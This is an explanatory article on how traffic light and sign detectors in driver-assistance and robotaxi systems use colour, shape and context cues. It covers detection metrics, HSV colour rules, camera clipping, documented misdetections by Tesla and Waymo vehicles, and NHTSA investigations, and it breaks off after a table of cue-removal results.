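# Colour cues and context cues in the detection of traffic lights and signs

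## The recognition task and the cues it rests on

Traffic light and sign recognition is the part of a driver-assistance or self-driving system that finds signals and signs in camera images and works out what they require of the vehicle. It relies mainly on cameras because signals and signs are small, finely detailed and coloured. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats lidar (distance measurement by laser) and radar as auxiliary, since they help to locate an object but rarely to identify what it means. Identification therefore depends mostly on the colour of the pixels, the shape of the object and its surroundings in the image.

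### Presence, state and relevance

Traffic light recognition for a vehicle nearing a junction has three parts. Detection finds whether and where a light appears in the image. State recognition identifies what the light shows: red, yellow, green, off or flashing, with or without an arrow. Relevance estimation determines whether the vehicle has to obey it. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues, 2025) includes all three in its definition of the task. Earlier work often covered fewer. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023), divides the task into finding the lights and classifying their colours and arrows, and mentions relevance mainly as a label in a few datasets.

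Relevance is hard to determine because a large junction shows a driver several lights at once, for different lanes. One published rule of thumb is to pick the largest and topmost light in the image. Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024), in *TLD-READY*, doubt that this works, because that light often belongs to another lane. Schmidt and colleagues take the majority state of the visible lights or, if there is no clear majority, the most cautious state. Their method takes little computation and needs no map, but it would output "green" for a car waiting in a left-turn lane under a single red arrow, with two green lights for the lanes beside it. Polley and colleagues instead detect the arrows painted on the road, identify those in the vehicle's own lane, and match them to the arrows on the lights. This gave 96% accuracy on DriveU, a large German dataset.

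Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, built a benchmark for this problem. For each front-view image, a model must give a colour and a stop-or-go verdict for going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. A manoeuvre with no signal of its own counts as "go". They call permitting a forbidden manoeuvre a false go, and forbidding a permitted one a false stop. On one part of the benchmark, the ordinary image classifier ResNet-18 got 89.8% of the verdicts right but permitted 32% of the manoeuvres that should have stopped. Its overall accuracy was high despite these errors because only about 24% of the labels are "stop", a share implied by the published rates. The team's own model, which combines a traffic-light detector with features of the whole scene, reached 93.6% accuracy and still had a false-go rate of 13.7%.

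Signs raise the same questions, but the weights differ. An ordinary sign does not change from one second to the next, and its meaning is printed on its face. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the United States Federal Highway Administration's manual for signs and signals, leaves the message to words, symbols and arrows, and standardises colours and shapes so that drivers can promptly recognise the class of sign. It reserves the octagon for STOP and the downward-pointing triangle for YIELD. A black-and-white photograph of a stop sign still contains the octagon and the four letters, so the red is partly redundant. (The codes are not universal. According to AARoads Wiki's *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, the treaty behind much of the world's signage allows warning signs to be triangles or diamonds.)

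A traffic light has a weaker backup cue, the position of the lit lamp. In the standard vertical arrangement, which FHWA's *Typical Arrangements of Signal Lenses in Signal Faces* lists first, red is at the top, yellow in the middle and green at the bottom. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, also requires a circular yellow to be between the red and all the other lamps. Position therefore confirms colour if the housing is visible to the camera. At night, the camera may capture only a coloured spot, without the housing needed to judge the lamp's position.

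### Detector outputs and scores

Most current systems start with an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box around the object, a class such as "red light" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The class comes from a fixed list, so the detector can mislabel objects whose class is not on it. Polley and colleagues found that their model labelled arrow types missing from its training data as plain circles or straight arrows. Unless someone has calibrated the detector, the confidence score cannot be read as a probability, and detections with a score of 0.9 may be right more or less often than 90% of the time.

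To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. The same position error lowers the IoU more for small lights than for large ones. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a detector adapted for lights as small as 3 × 10 pixels. If a box of that size is one pixel too far to the side, the two boxes share 20 of the 40 pixels they cover, and the IoU is 0.5. If it is two pixels off, the IoU is 0.2, and the evaluator records both a miss and a false alarm even though the detector found the light. For a box ten times as wide and tall, a one-pixel error leaves the IoU at 0.94.

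Two ratios follow from the matching:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a detection. Raising the threshold usually removes false positives but also loses some real lights. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. mAP50 uses an IoU level of 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages over levels from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

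Polley and colleagues follow the usual convention and compute these scores with a confidence threshold of 0.001, allowing up to 300 detections per image. That threshold is sensible for drawing the curve, but no car could act on every detection above it, so the AP does not give the rate of false alarms that a passenger would experience. The choice of test images matters even more for interpreting the scores. On two American datasets, most of their models reached up to 0.95 mAP on validation images that they had split off from the original training data, but only about 0.65 at best on separate test images. mAP also does not measure relevance, so a detector could score a perfect 1.0 without identifying which light to obey.

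### Colour, shape, context and shortcuts

A colour cue is evidence from the hue, saturation or brightness of the pixels. A shape cue is evidence from the form of the object, such as the round lamp, the dark housing or the outline and lettering of a sign. A context cue is evidence from outside the object: the background, other objects, position in the scene, a map or earlier frames.

*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 240 papers and quotes several definitions of context. The broadest includes an object's own colour and texture, while an older one, by Galleguillos and Belongie, restricts context to information beyond the local visual features. The narrower definition is the useful one for traffic lights, because under the broad one it makes no sense to ask whether a detector relied on colour or on context. The review also sorts context into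 prior knowledge, which is available before looking at the image (for example, that a lion is unlikely on a city street), local context, which comes from the area around the object, and global context, which comes from the whole scene.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is. If every traffic light in a training set hangs against open sky, sky around a small bright spot predicts "traffic light". Training does not penalise a detector for relying on that cue, but the detector may then miss a light in front of a brick wall. Colour can be a shortcut in the same way if the training images contain few other red things. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, because redness determines whether a traffic light is red but not whether an object is a traffic light.

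Shortcuts could explain the fall from 0.95 to 0.65 mAP, but new streets, weather and lighting could too, so the fall is only weak evidence of shortcuts.

A good detector should not ignore colour or context. Colour shows the state of a light, and without it a system would have only lamp position to go on. Context matters because distant lights occupy few pixels. The camera used for LISA, an American dataset, has a horizontal field of view of about 43° across 1,280 pixels. At 100 metres, a lamp 30 cm wide, a common size, is therefore about 5 pixels wide in the image, and a car at 50 km/h travels that distance in seven seconds. According to an analysis reported by Pavlitska and colleagues, the layers of Inception-v3, a widely used network, could not guarantee the detection of objects 5 pixels wide.

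The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that many annotated lights look ambiguous enough to also challenge human observers who have only the image. An annotator who labels one of them anyway is probably using context from neighbouring frames or the other lights at the junction.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. In its odds form it reads:

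odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a detector finds a red blob in one part of the image. If such a blob is 50 times more likely when a traffic light is there than when one is not, the likelihood ratio is 50.

Suppose first that the setting makes a light improbable, with a prior of 1 in 1,000. A red blob raises the odds of a light from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100,000 such places, 100 have a light. If half of these lights produce a red blob, there are 50 blobs from lights. If 1% of the other 99,900 places also produce one, from sources such as tail lamps and awnings, there are 999 more. Lights therefore account for only 50 of the 1,049 blobs, or about 5%.

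Suppose the same blob, with identical pixels, appears above the stop line of a junction where the prior is 90%, perhaps because a map records a light there. The odds then rise from 9:1 to 450:1, which is a probability of about 99.8%.

A wrong prior distorts the result through the same multiplication. If road workers put a temporary signal on a country road where the system assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a light, the system gives the real red light only 5%. To reach 90%, the evidence from the object itself would need a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. A clear view of the housing might supply that at close range, but is unlikely to at 100 metres. If the crew has removed the light and the map is out of date, a red shop sign in the right spot gets 99.8%, up from the 90% the system assumes before it detects any blob.

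The example overstates the benefit of context because it uses the same ratio of 50 in both places. Cars also queue at junctions with their brake lamps on, so red blobs without a traffic light are more common there. If the ratio at the junction were 5, the probability would be 97.8%, and one such blob in 46 would be a false alarm. A neural detector normally learns something like a prior from how often lights appear in each kind of scene in its training images, rather than applying the rule explicitly, and nobody can simply look that number up and correct it.

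The same arithmetic applies to precision, which is the probability that a light is real given that the detector has reported one. A detector tested on images that nearly all contain lights will look more precise than it would on motorway images, almost none of which do.

### Three ways to fail

One kind of failure is a false positive, in which the system mistakes another coloured object, such as a red flag or a tail lamp, for a signal. This happens when colour outweighs all the other cues or when the setting makes a traffic light seem likely. Better shape evidence helps, and so does training on images with many red objects but no traffic lights.

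Another error is a false negative, in which the system misses a real signal because its surroundings are unusual. Jamali and colleagues list out-of-context objects among the persistent problems in object detection, and the temporary light on the country road is an example. If a designer gives context more weight so that the detector rejects red flags in odd places, the detector also becomes more likely to reject real lights in odd places.

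The remaining failure concerns a genuine signal, or a picture of one, that is not in force. Examples are a green light for the next lane, a stop sign printed on an advertisement, a traffic light on the back of a lorry, and a speed limit sign still standing after the roadworks have gone. FHWA's manual requires signs to be removed once the conditions behind them have ended, but a camera cannot check whether this was done. In all these cases the detector may have identified the shape and colour correctly, and an evaluator may count the detection as correct, depending on the annotation rules. A sharper image of the sign would not help much, because the evidence that it is not in force is nearly always outside the bounding box, in details such as the edge of the poster, the lorry underneath, or the lane that the light faces.

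## Mistakes reported on the road

Most public evidence of these failures comes from drivers who filmed their own dashboards, nearly always in Teslas. Teslas do not necessarily make more mistakes than other cars. Tesla sells its driver assistance to ordinary owners, and the car's screen shows the traffic lights and signs that the software has detected, so owners can see a mistake and post it. The company offers two systems, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD), and both need a driver to watch the road and step in. Waymo, the other company that comes up repeatedly, runs taxis without a driver. Its mistakes usually become public when a bystander films the car from outside, which shows how the car moved but not what its software detected.

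### Coloured objects that are not signals

In July 2021 a Tesla owner drove down a highway towards a low, yellow moon, and the car kept detecting it as a yellow traffic light. In a post preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, he wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". According to Levin in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, another owner posted a video of the same mistake, and others had reported cars that mistook the sun for a red light.

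The moon's yellow colour is the obvious explanation for the mistake, but its round shape, brightness and position just above the road, where traffic lights hang, could also have contributed. Colour and position are linked because the moon looks yellow when it is low and its light passes through more air. A high moon is whiter and also outside the part of the image where lights usually appear. Drivers often pass under high white moons without such reports, but that does not show whether colour or position made the difference.

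A video of the car's display can't show which cue caused a false detection, because the display shows only the end of the process. Later software may drop a detection or smooth it over several frames, and the screen draws whatever remains as a standard icon. A yellow icon looks the same whether the hue, the round outline or the place in the scene pushed the detection score over the threshold. A phone camera also records colour and brightness differently from the car's own cameras, so the video doesn't show the image the software received. To find the cue, someone would have to change one feature and keep the rest the same, which happens on the road only by luck. For instance, if the software mistook a yellow moon for a traffic light, they could show it the same moon at the same height in white.

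In October 2020, a Model 3 on Autopilot faced two vertical flags at a petrol station, each with the name "coop" in bold, rounded red and orange letters. *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes how the traffic lights on the car's display flickered between red and yellow as the flags moved, and lit up when the lettering was readable. The dye in the cloth did not change, so redness alone was probably not enough, and the letters also had to form round shapes. Among the road videos, this is about the closest to a controlled test, but it is a loose one because a fold in a flag hides some of the red as well as bending the letters. Schrader does not report any braking, but suggests that the driver press the accelerator, which may mean that the car was limiting its speed.

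Tesla had released the feature behind these errors, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, only that April, as a beta that owners had to switch on themselves. Soon afterwards, Levin reports, an owner filmed his car slowing down on a 40 mph road for a roadside Burger King sign and then carrying on. The car may have carried on because it got close enough to distinguish the sign from a stop sign. From far away, a red sign on a pole is a few pixels of the right colour in the right place, and a camera can't resolve its shape and letters until the car is closer. But the video would look the same if the software had rejected the sign for some other reason.

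Purple street lamps are harder to explain by colour. Some white LED lamps are blue LEDs under a phosphor coating, and when the coating fails they turn bluish or purple. In *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*, an undated post on a Tesla owners' forum, RNHurt says that a 2020 Model X in Kentucky displayed such lamps as green traffic lights at almost every junction. The lamps would not look green to a driver, but the software may have had only a few states to choose from, with green the nearest. That would not explain why it detected a traffic light at all. The lamp's position may, because a bright point high up at the corner of a junction is something a detector has learned to associate with traffic lights.

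The owner had seldom used FSD at night and did not know whether the car would act on these lights or only display them. Levin argues that it is safer for a Tesla to recognise too many lights and signs than too few. That is mostly right for false reds, although sudden braking on a highway is also dangerous. But if the car acted on a false green next to a real red light, it could drive into the junction.

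There seems to be no documented road case of a car mistaking a plain red jacket or green coat for a traffic light. The closest case involves a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. This absence is only weak evidence that the error does not happen, because drivers have little reason to post a video of a false light that appears on the screen for half a second while the car is slowing for the pedestrian anyway.

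### Real signals and pictures that are not in force

In June 2021 the driver of a Tesla Model 3 filmed traffic lights streaming across the car's display at more than 80 mph, apparently from the vehicle in front. A second video showed that this vehicle was a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. Futurism reported that the car never seemed to brake hard for them, and named the system as Autopilot. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* attributes the same event to FSD, so it is uncertain which software was involved.

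The detector correctly identified these as traffic lights, but they were not relevant to the car. The software may also have assumed that each detected light was fixed to the ground, as nearly all traffic lights are, and added a new one every time the truck moved on, which would explain the stream of icons. The video does not make clear why the car did not brake. The lights were off, so there was no red to obey, but the driving software may also have discarded lights in the middle of a highway while the screen kept showing them.

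In April 2021, according to Levin, a Tesla owner reported that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road, and his video suggested that the cause was a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The repetition rules out a chance misdetection. A wrong map entry could also have stopped the car there every time, but the billboard is the more plausible explanation. If the billboard was to blame, checking the detected sign against a map might have prevented the stops. Researchers make phantoms to deceive cars in adversarial tests, but nobody put up this picture for that purpose.

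The T-shirt case is closer to an experiment. Jason B Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, wore a shirt with a stop sign on it and showed it to passing Waymo cars. Carscoops describes three rounds, and in the first, Carr stepped out from behind parked cars and the Waymo stopped. Commenters objected that it may have stopped for a man about to walk into the road, so he tried again from the pavement, and a car still stopped. In the third round, at night, the cars stopped only on some attempts, perhaps because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

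Carr thinks the cars mistook him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If he is right, the software combined a person with the word STOP, which at roadworks is an instruction that drivers must follow, and was wrong only about his authority to give it. It did not mistake the shirt for a metal sign on a post. The cars may also have been responding to a man standing at the kerb and facing the traffic, whatever he was wearing. A run with Carr at the same spot in a plain shirt would have tested this, but Carscoops mentions none. Waymo did not immediately answer the magazine's questions. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, a 2024 entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states as fact that the system misread the shirt as a real traffic signal, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports and adds no evidence.

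The evidence for a story about a bus advertisement is weaker still. In early 2026 John McDermid, a British professor who advises the government on autonomous vehicles, said that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because it mistook the life-size actors on a film poster for pedestrians. The mistake is the same as with the billboard, although it involves neither a light nor a sign. Guessing Headlights named Waymo in its headline but admitted in the article that McDermid had not given a company or a date. The film came out in 2015, before Waymo had its present name. There is no video, and the car could have braked for the bus itself.

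### Missed signals

In 2026 another vehicle's dashboard camera filmed a Waymo taxi on Irving Boulevard in Dallas entering a junction against a red light and driving through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt. In FOX 4's report, *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, the witness said the car kept edging forward, almost as if it were going to turn, and then drove straight out. Waymo's explanation was that the light was "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the right-turn lane.

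This is one of the few cases in which a company has named a visual cause, here the brightness of the light. The explanation may well be true, because road authorities often fit signals with visors or louvres that hide them from neighbouring lanes, so a light can look dim from the side by design. A car in that position needs context to make up for the dim light, such as the other lights at the junction and the crossing traffic. But Waymo did not say in its statement how the software interpreted the light. The software may have missed it, detected it and classed it as off, or assigned it to a different lane. The edging forward would fit a light classed as off, because drivers in the United States generally have to treat a dark signal as a stop sign and go when the way is clear, but it would also fit an uncertain classification.

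A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, is even weaker evidence about cues. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. The software might have failed to detect the sign, but it might also have detected it and not braked, or the assistance in use might not have covered stop signs.

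A rule to ignore all lights on vehicles would have prevented the errors that the truck caused on the highway display, but it would fail with school buses, because traffic in the United States must stop for a school bus that has halted with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December. According to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026), most of the incidents that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had identified came after the fix. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the query is also meant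 to find out why the violations continued, so the cause had not yet been established. The cars may have missed the lamps, or detected them and applied the wrong rule.

These cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody has counted the moons, flags and junctions that the same cars passed without trouble. Missed signals also leave less evidence than false ones, because the display shows nothing unusual to film and an attentive driver who brakes in time may never report the miss. The cases do not show a trend either. Tesla has updated its software many times since 2021, and a shortage of new moon videos could mean that the company fixed the fault or that people lost interest in posting them.

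### The investigation of red-light running

Unlike bystanders, NHTSA can demand vehicle logs. On 7 October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and records 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

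Those totals cover more than red lights, including cars that moved into opposing lanes or went straight on from a turn-only lane. For red signals, the agency lists 18 complaints, one media report, and six crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing federal order. Four of the crashes caused injuries. Some drivers complained that the car did not stay stopped or did not stop fully. Others said that it failed to detect the signal's state and display it correctly, and only these complaints point directly to a problem with recognition.

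Two details in the document count against a simple failure to recognise red. In at least some of the incidents, the car came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction. The red light most likely made it stop, so the error came later. The software may have lost track of the light, switched to a green one meant for another lane, or planned badly with the right information. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests a cause particular to that junction, such as the placing of the lights, the lane layout or a map error, because a general confusion of red and green would show up all over the country. NHTSA does not say what the cause was or what Tesla changed.

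An error of relevance can easily look like an error of colour. A driver in Houston told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD was driving through red lights and stopping at green ones, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. A system that confused the two colours would behave this way, but so would one that identified every colour correctly and followed the lights for the crossing road, which are normally red when the driver's own lights are green.

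By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the federal order and 4 media reports. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the system classified the signals, whether it was right, and whether what it perceived conflicted with map data. The agency also asked for Tesla's own account of the causes. The answers could show whether the system misread a light's state, chose the wrong light or made a planning error. They would not necessarily show whether colour or context led to the mistake, because a log may record that the system classified a light as green without recording why. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the software on the recorded images with one cue altered.

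Tesla was supposed to answer NHTSA's questions by 19 January 2026, but it told the agency that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated records, and that it still had 8,313 records to read by hand. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most questions, including the one about causes, to 23 February. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to provide its records of tests and software changes. Tesla's difficulty suggests that even the manufacturer had no ready list of the red lights its cars had run.

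The investigation still appears to be open and in its first stage. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it in October 2026 but reported no upgrade, closure or recall, and none seems to have been reported in November. NHTSA has published no finding that attributes the violations to colour, context or any other cue.

A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD is further along. In it, the agency is examining whether the system detects when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and in each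 of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The upgraded investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, a figure that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* takes from Electrek. Glare can also hide a traffic light, but these crashes are not evidence about red-light running. Outsiders may not learn much more about their causes, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction when Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* described them.

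## How colour becomes a signal state

A signal lamp emits light, a camera turns it into three numbers per pixel, and a classifier turns those numbers into a state, such as green, which is then logged. Zhao and colleagues argue in their survey that recognising the state takes more than classifying colour, because arrows, flashing and pictograms also carry meaning. But even the colour of a plain round lamp is hard to identify correctly, because it can change at every step.

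### From the lamp to the pixel

A camera sensor measures light behind red, green and blue filters. The filters pass overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so a red lamp also produces a weak signal in the green pixels and a weaker one in the blue. Each channel has a maximum value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the camera records any brighter light as that value. Engineers call this sensor saturation, but "clipping" is clearer here because saturation is also the name of a colour measure discussed below.

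Clipping changes a lamp's colour as well as its brightness. Suppose a red lamp has the RGB values (200, 24, 8) at a suitable exposure, and the values grow in proportion to the exposure, ignoring the brightness curve that real cameras also apply. At eight times the exposure, the red value would be 1,600 but stops at 255, while green and blue reach 192 and 64, which makes the lamp orange. At sixteen times the exposure it is (255, 255, 128), a pale yellow, and at thirty-two times it is white. A lamp usually looks brightest at its centre, so a photograph can show a red lamp with a white core, a yellow ring and a red rim. Night scenes are the most prone to this, because the camera's exposure is set for a dark street.

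White balance can shift the colour too. Daylight and street lighting have different tints, so the camera multiplies the three colour channels by different factors to make grey surfaces look grey. This correction suits objects that reflect the light around them, such as jackets and signs. A traffic light emits its own light, so the correction adds a tint that the lamp does not have. The correction is imperfect even for signs. The colour-based road sign detector described in *Color Segmentation on FPGA Using Minimum Distance Classifier* (Zhao, Thörnberg and colleagues, 2012) needed two reference values for red to cope with different lighting.

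LED signals add a timing problem, because many LEDs switch on and off faster than the eye can follow. *VDFP* (2026) and *RIFLE* (2025) both deal with the stripes this causes in pictures of screens. The stripes come from a mismatch between the pulsing and the camera's rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. A distant traffic light covers only a few rows, so it would look entirely lit or entirely dark instead of striped. If a lamp is on for 5 milliseconds and then off for 5, a 1-millisecond exposure falls wholly within the dark interval 40% of the time, and the light looks off. A 10-millisecond exposure always catches a full pulse.

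Longer exposures reduce flicker but worsen clipping. Many driving cameras combine several exposures into one image to get around this, but this introduces other faults. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) tested a pulsed light on a comma 3X, a commercial driver-assistance device. The device's images showed glare, clipping near the source and a dark horizontal band.

### Hue thresholds

Colour rules rarely use RGB values directly, because all three change when the light gets brighter or dimmer. Most convert them first to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position on a colour circle, saturation is how far the colour is from grey, and value is the brightness of the strongest channel. If max and min are the largest and smallest of the three RGB values, then:

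value = max

saturation = 255 × (max − min) / max

hue = 30 × (G − B) / (max − min), when red is the largest

If the hue is negative, the program adds 180. When green is largest, the hue is 60 + 30 × (B − R) / (max − min), and when blue is largest, it is 120 + 30 × (R − G) / (max − min). The scale runs from 0 to 180 instead of 360 so that a hue fits into one byte. Red is at both ends of the scale, yellow is near 30, green near 60 and blue near 120.

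Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, use such a rule to label traffic lights in a driving dataset built on Waymo's recordings. Human annotators first click on each light that matters, and a segmentation model traces its outline. The rule then looks only at the pixels inside the outline and keeps those with a value of at least 150. If fewer than ten pixels are that bright, it uses all of them. It reports a colour if at least ten pixels, and at least 0.5% of those under consideration, meet these thresholds:

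| State | Hue | Minimum saturation | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–25 or 160–180 | 50 | 80 |
| Yellow | 20–50 | 25 | 120 |
| Green | 50–95 | 40 | 40 |

The minimum values matter only when too few pixels are bright, because otherwise the cutoff at 150 is stricter. The low threshold of 0.5% suits clipped lamps because, although their white core has zero saturation and fails the thresholds in all three rows, a thin coloured ring around it can still pass.

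A lit red lamp with RGB (230, 40, 30) has a hue of 30 × 10 / 200 = 1.5, a saturation of 222 and a value of 230. A red jacket with RGB (180, 30, 25) has a hue of 30 × 5 / 155, or about 1, a saturation of 220 and a value of 180. Both pass every threshold for red. Their hues differ by about half a step, and the range for red is more than 40 steps wide. A stricter brightness cut would separate them, but it would fail with a dimmer lamp or a jacket in full sun. The rule works only because it runs inside regions that someone has already identified as traffic lights.

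Within those regions, the rule works well for red and green. It agreed with the human label on 97.81% of 11,318 hand-labelled lights. Bao and colleagues call this agreement rather than accuracy because the human labels can be ambiguous too. The rule confused red and green in 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, depending on the part of the data. The higher rate, about one light in 75, may be tolerable in training labels but would be dangerous if a car had no other evidence.

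The rule does much worse on yellow, finding only 42% of the yellow lights in one part of the data and 59% in another. Overall agreement is still high because yellow lights are rare. Judging from the published rates, only about 100 of the 5,300 lights in the part with 42% recall were yellow, so a rule that never output yellow could still have scored about 98%, close to the actual rule's 98.28%.

Looser thresholds for yellow raised its recall there to 87%, but precision fell from 95% to 6% and overall agreement fell to 73.47%. An intermediate setting reached 69% recall at 41% precision. Most of the false yellows under the loose setting were red lights. Clipping would explain this, since the overexposed red lamp in the example above has a hue of 20 at eight times the exposure and 30 at sixteen times, well inside the range for yellow.

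White balance could explain some of the missed yellows. A yellow lamp with RGB (250, 150, 12) has a hue of about 17, which falls only in the red range. If the camera multiplies red by 0.7 and blue by 1.6, the values become (175, 150, 19) and the hue becomes about 25, at the end of the red range and well inside the yellow range. The same correction moves the red lamp's hue from 1.5 to 178, which is still red. A yellow lamp's hue depends on the balance between two strong channels, so a small change in either channel changes the hue a lot. Bao and colleagues kept the strict thresholds, used the rule only for red and green, and had people label the yellow lights.

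### Colour rules without a detector

Developers once used colour rules to find the lights as well. In *Traffic Light Detection*, Philipsen, Jensen and colleagues (2015) compared three methods on 14,386 daytime frames from the LISA dataset. One searched for pixels that matched colour histograms of red, yellow and green lamps, and another for bright spots, without using colour. The third was a learned detector that combined three colour channels with seven channels describing edges. The learned detector had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.40 on one drive and 0.32 on the other, more than ten times that of either of the other methods.

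The two rules did poorly partly because they found the glowing spot and then had to guess the box around the whole housing, and many of their boxes failed the overlap test. All three methods scored clearly better when Philipsen and colleagues halved the required overlap to 25%. The winning detector also used colour, so the result does not show that colour is useless for detection.

The earlier greyscale methods that Philipsen and colleagues describe are less sensitive to colour distortion. One found 90% of the lights in its test set, but it also produced a very large number of false candidates and relied on a later classifier to reject them and identify the state. Colour rules accept anything of the right colour and size. The sign detector that needed two reds, for example, also marked yellow buildings as signs because it accepted any yellow area of suitable size and proportions.

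Current systems mostly use a neural network to find the light, and some still apply a colour rule afterwards. Polley and colleagues describe one that runs a YOLOv8 detector to find the light, then an HSV filter to determine its state, and reaches about 95% accuracy on roughly 3,000 lights. Colour rules have also been built into the network. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) presents a detector with HSV masks that emphasise blue regions, plus a connection that preserves the original image so that the network can still use evidence the masks would have removed.

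### The position of the lit lamp

The position of the lit lamp is the backup cue to the state, and clipping does not change it. In an upright housing with three lamps, the lamp centres lie at about one sixth, one half and five sixths of the height. A lamp that clipping has turned white in the image is therefore red if it is at the top.

However, using position to tell which lamp is lit requires locating the top and bottom of the housing accurately. In a box 3 pixels wide and 10 high, the lamp centres are only about 3.3 pixels apart. If the detector places the box 2 pixels too high, the red lamp falls into the middle third and looks like yellow. Position is therefore least reliable for distant lights, which also have few coloured pixels.

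The meaning of a lamp's position also depends on the type of housing. *Virtual Windshields* (2014) describes the Portuguese rule for places where an upright housing does not fit, which puts the lamps in a row with red on the left, yellow in the middle and green on the right. A program that measured only height would place all three in the middle and classify them as yellow. Pedestrian signals in Portugal have two lamps, so green is in the lower half and there is no middle. A single flashing lamp has no relative position. The DriveU dataset, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, has labels for the orientation of the housing and the number of lamps, which a model needs to learn these differences. It also has a state for red and yellow lit together, which a rule that looks for one lit lamp can't represent.

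In *FRSign* (2020), a dataset of French railway signals, the first position on one type of three-lamp panel can hold a violet, red or yellow lamp. The state of that panel therefore can't be identified from position alone.

At night, the housing may not be visible and a long exposure can clip the lamp's colour, so the two cues tend to fail together. Earlier frames can help, and Schmidt and colleagues cite work in which models classify the state better when they take a sequence of frames. They also describe a system that recognises individual lamps instead of the whole housing, which makes it more robust to regional differences in how lamps are arranged.

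### How far neural networks depend on colour

A neural network has no explicit threshold for red, so researchers have to change the colours in an image and measure how the network's output changes. Most of the careful experiments test classifiers, which assign one label to an image of an object and don't have to locate it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. They cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape, smoothed it to reduce texture, or converted it to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

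| | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| EfficientNet | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

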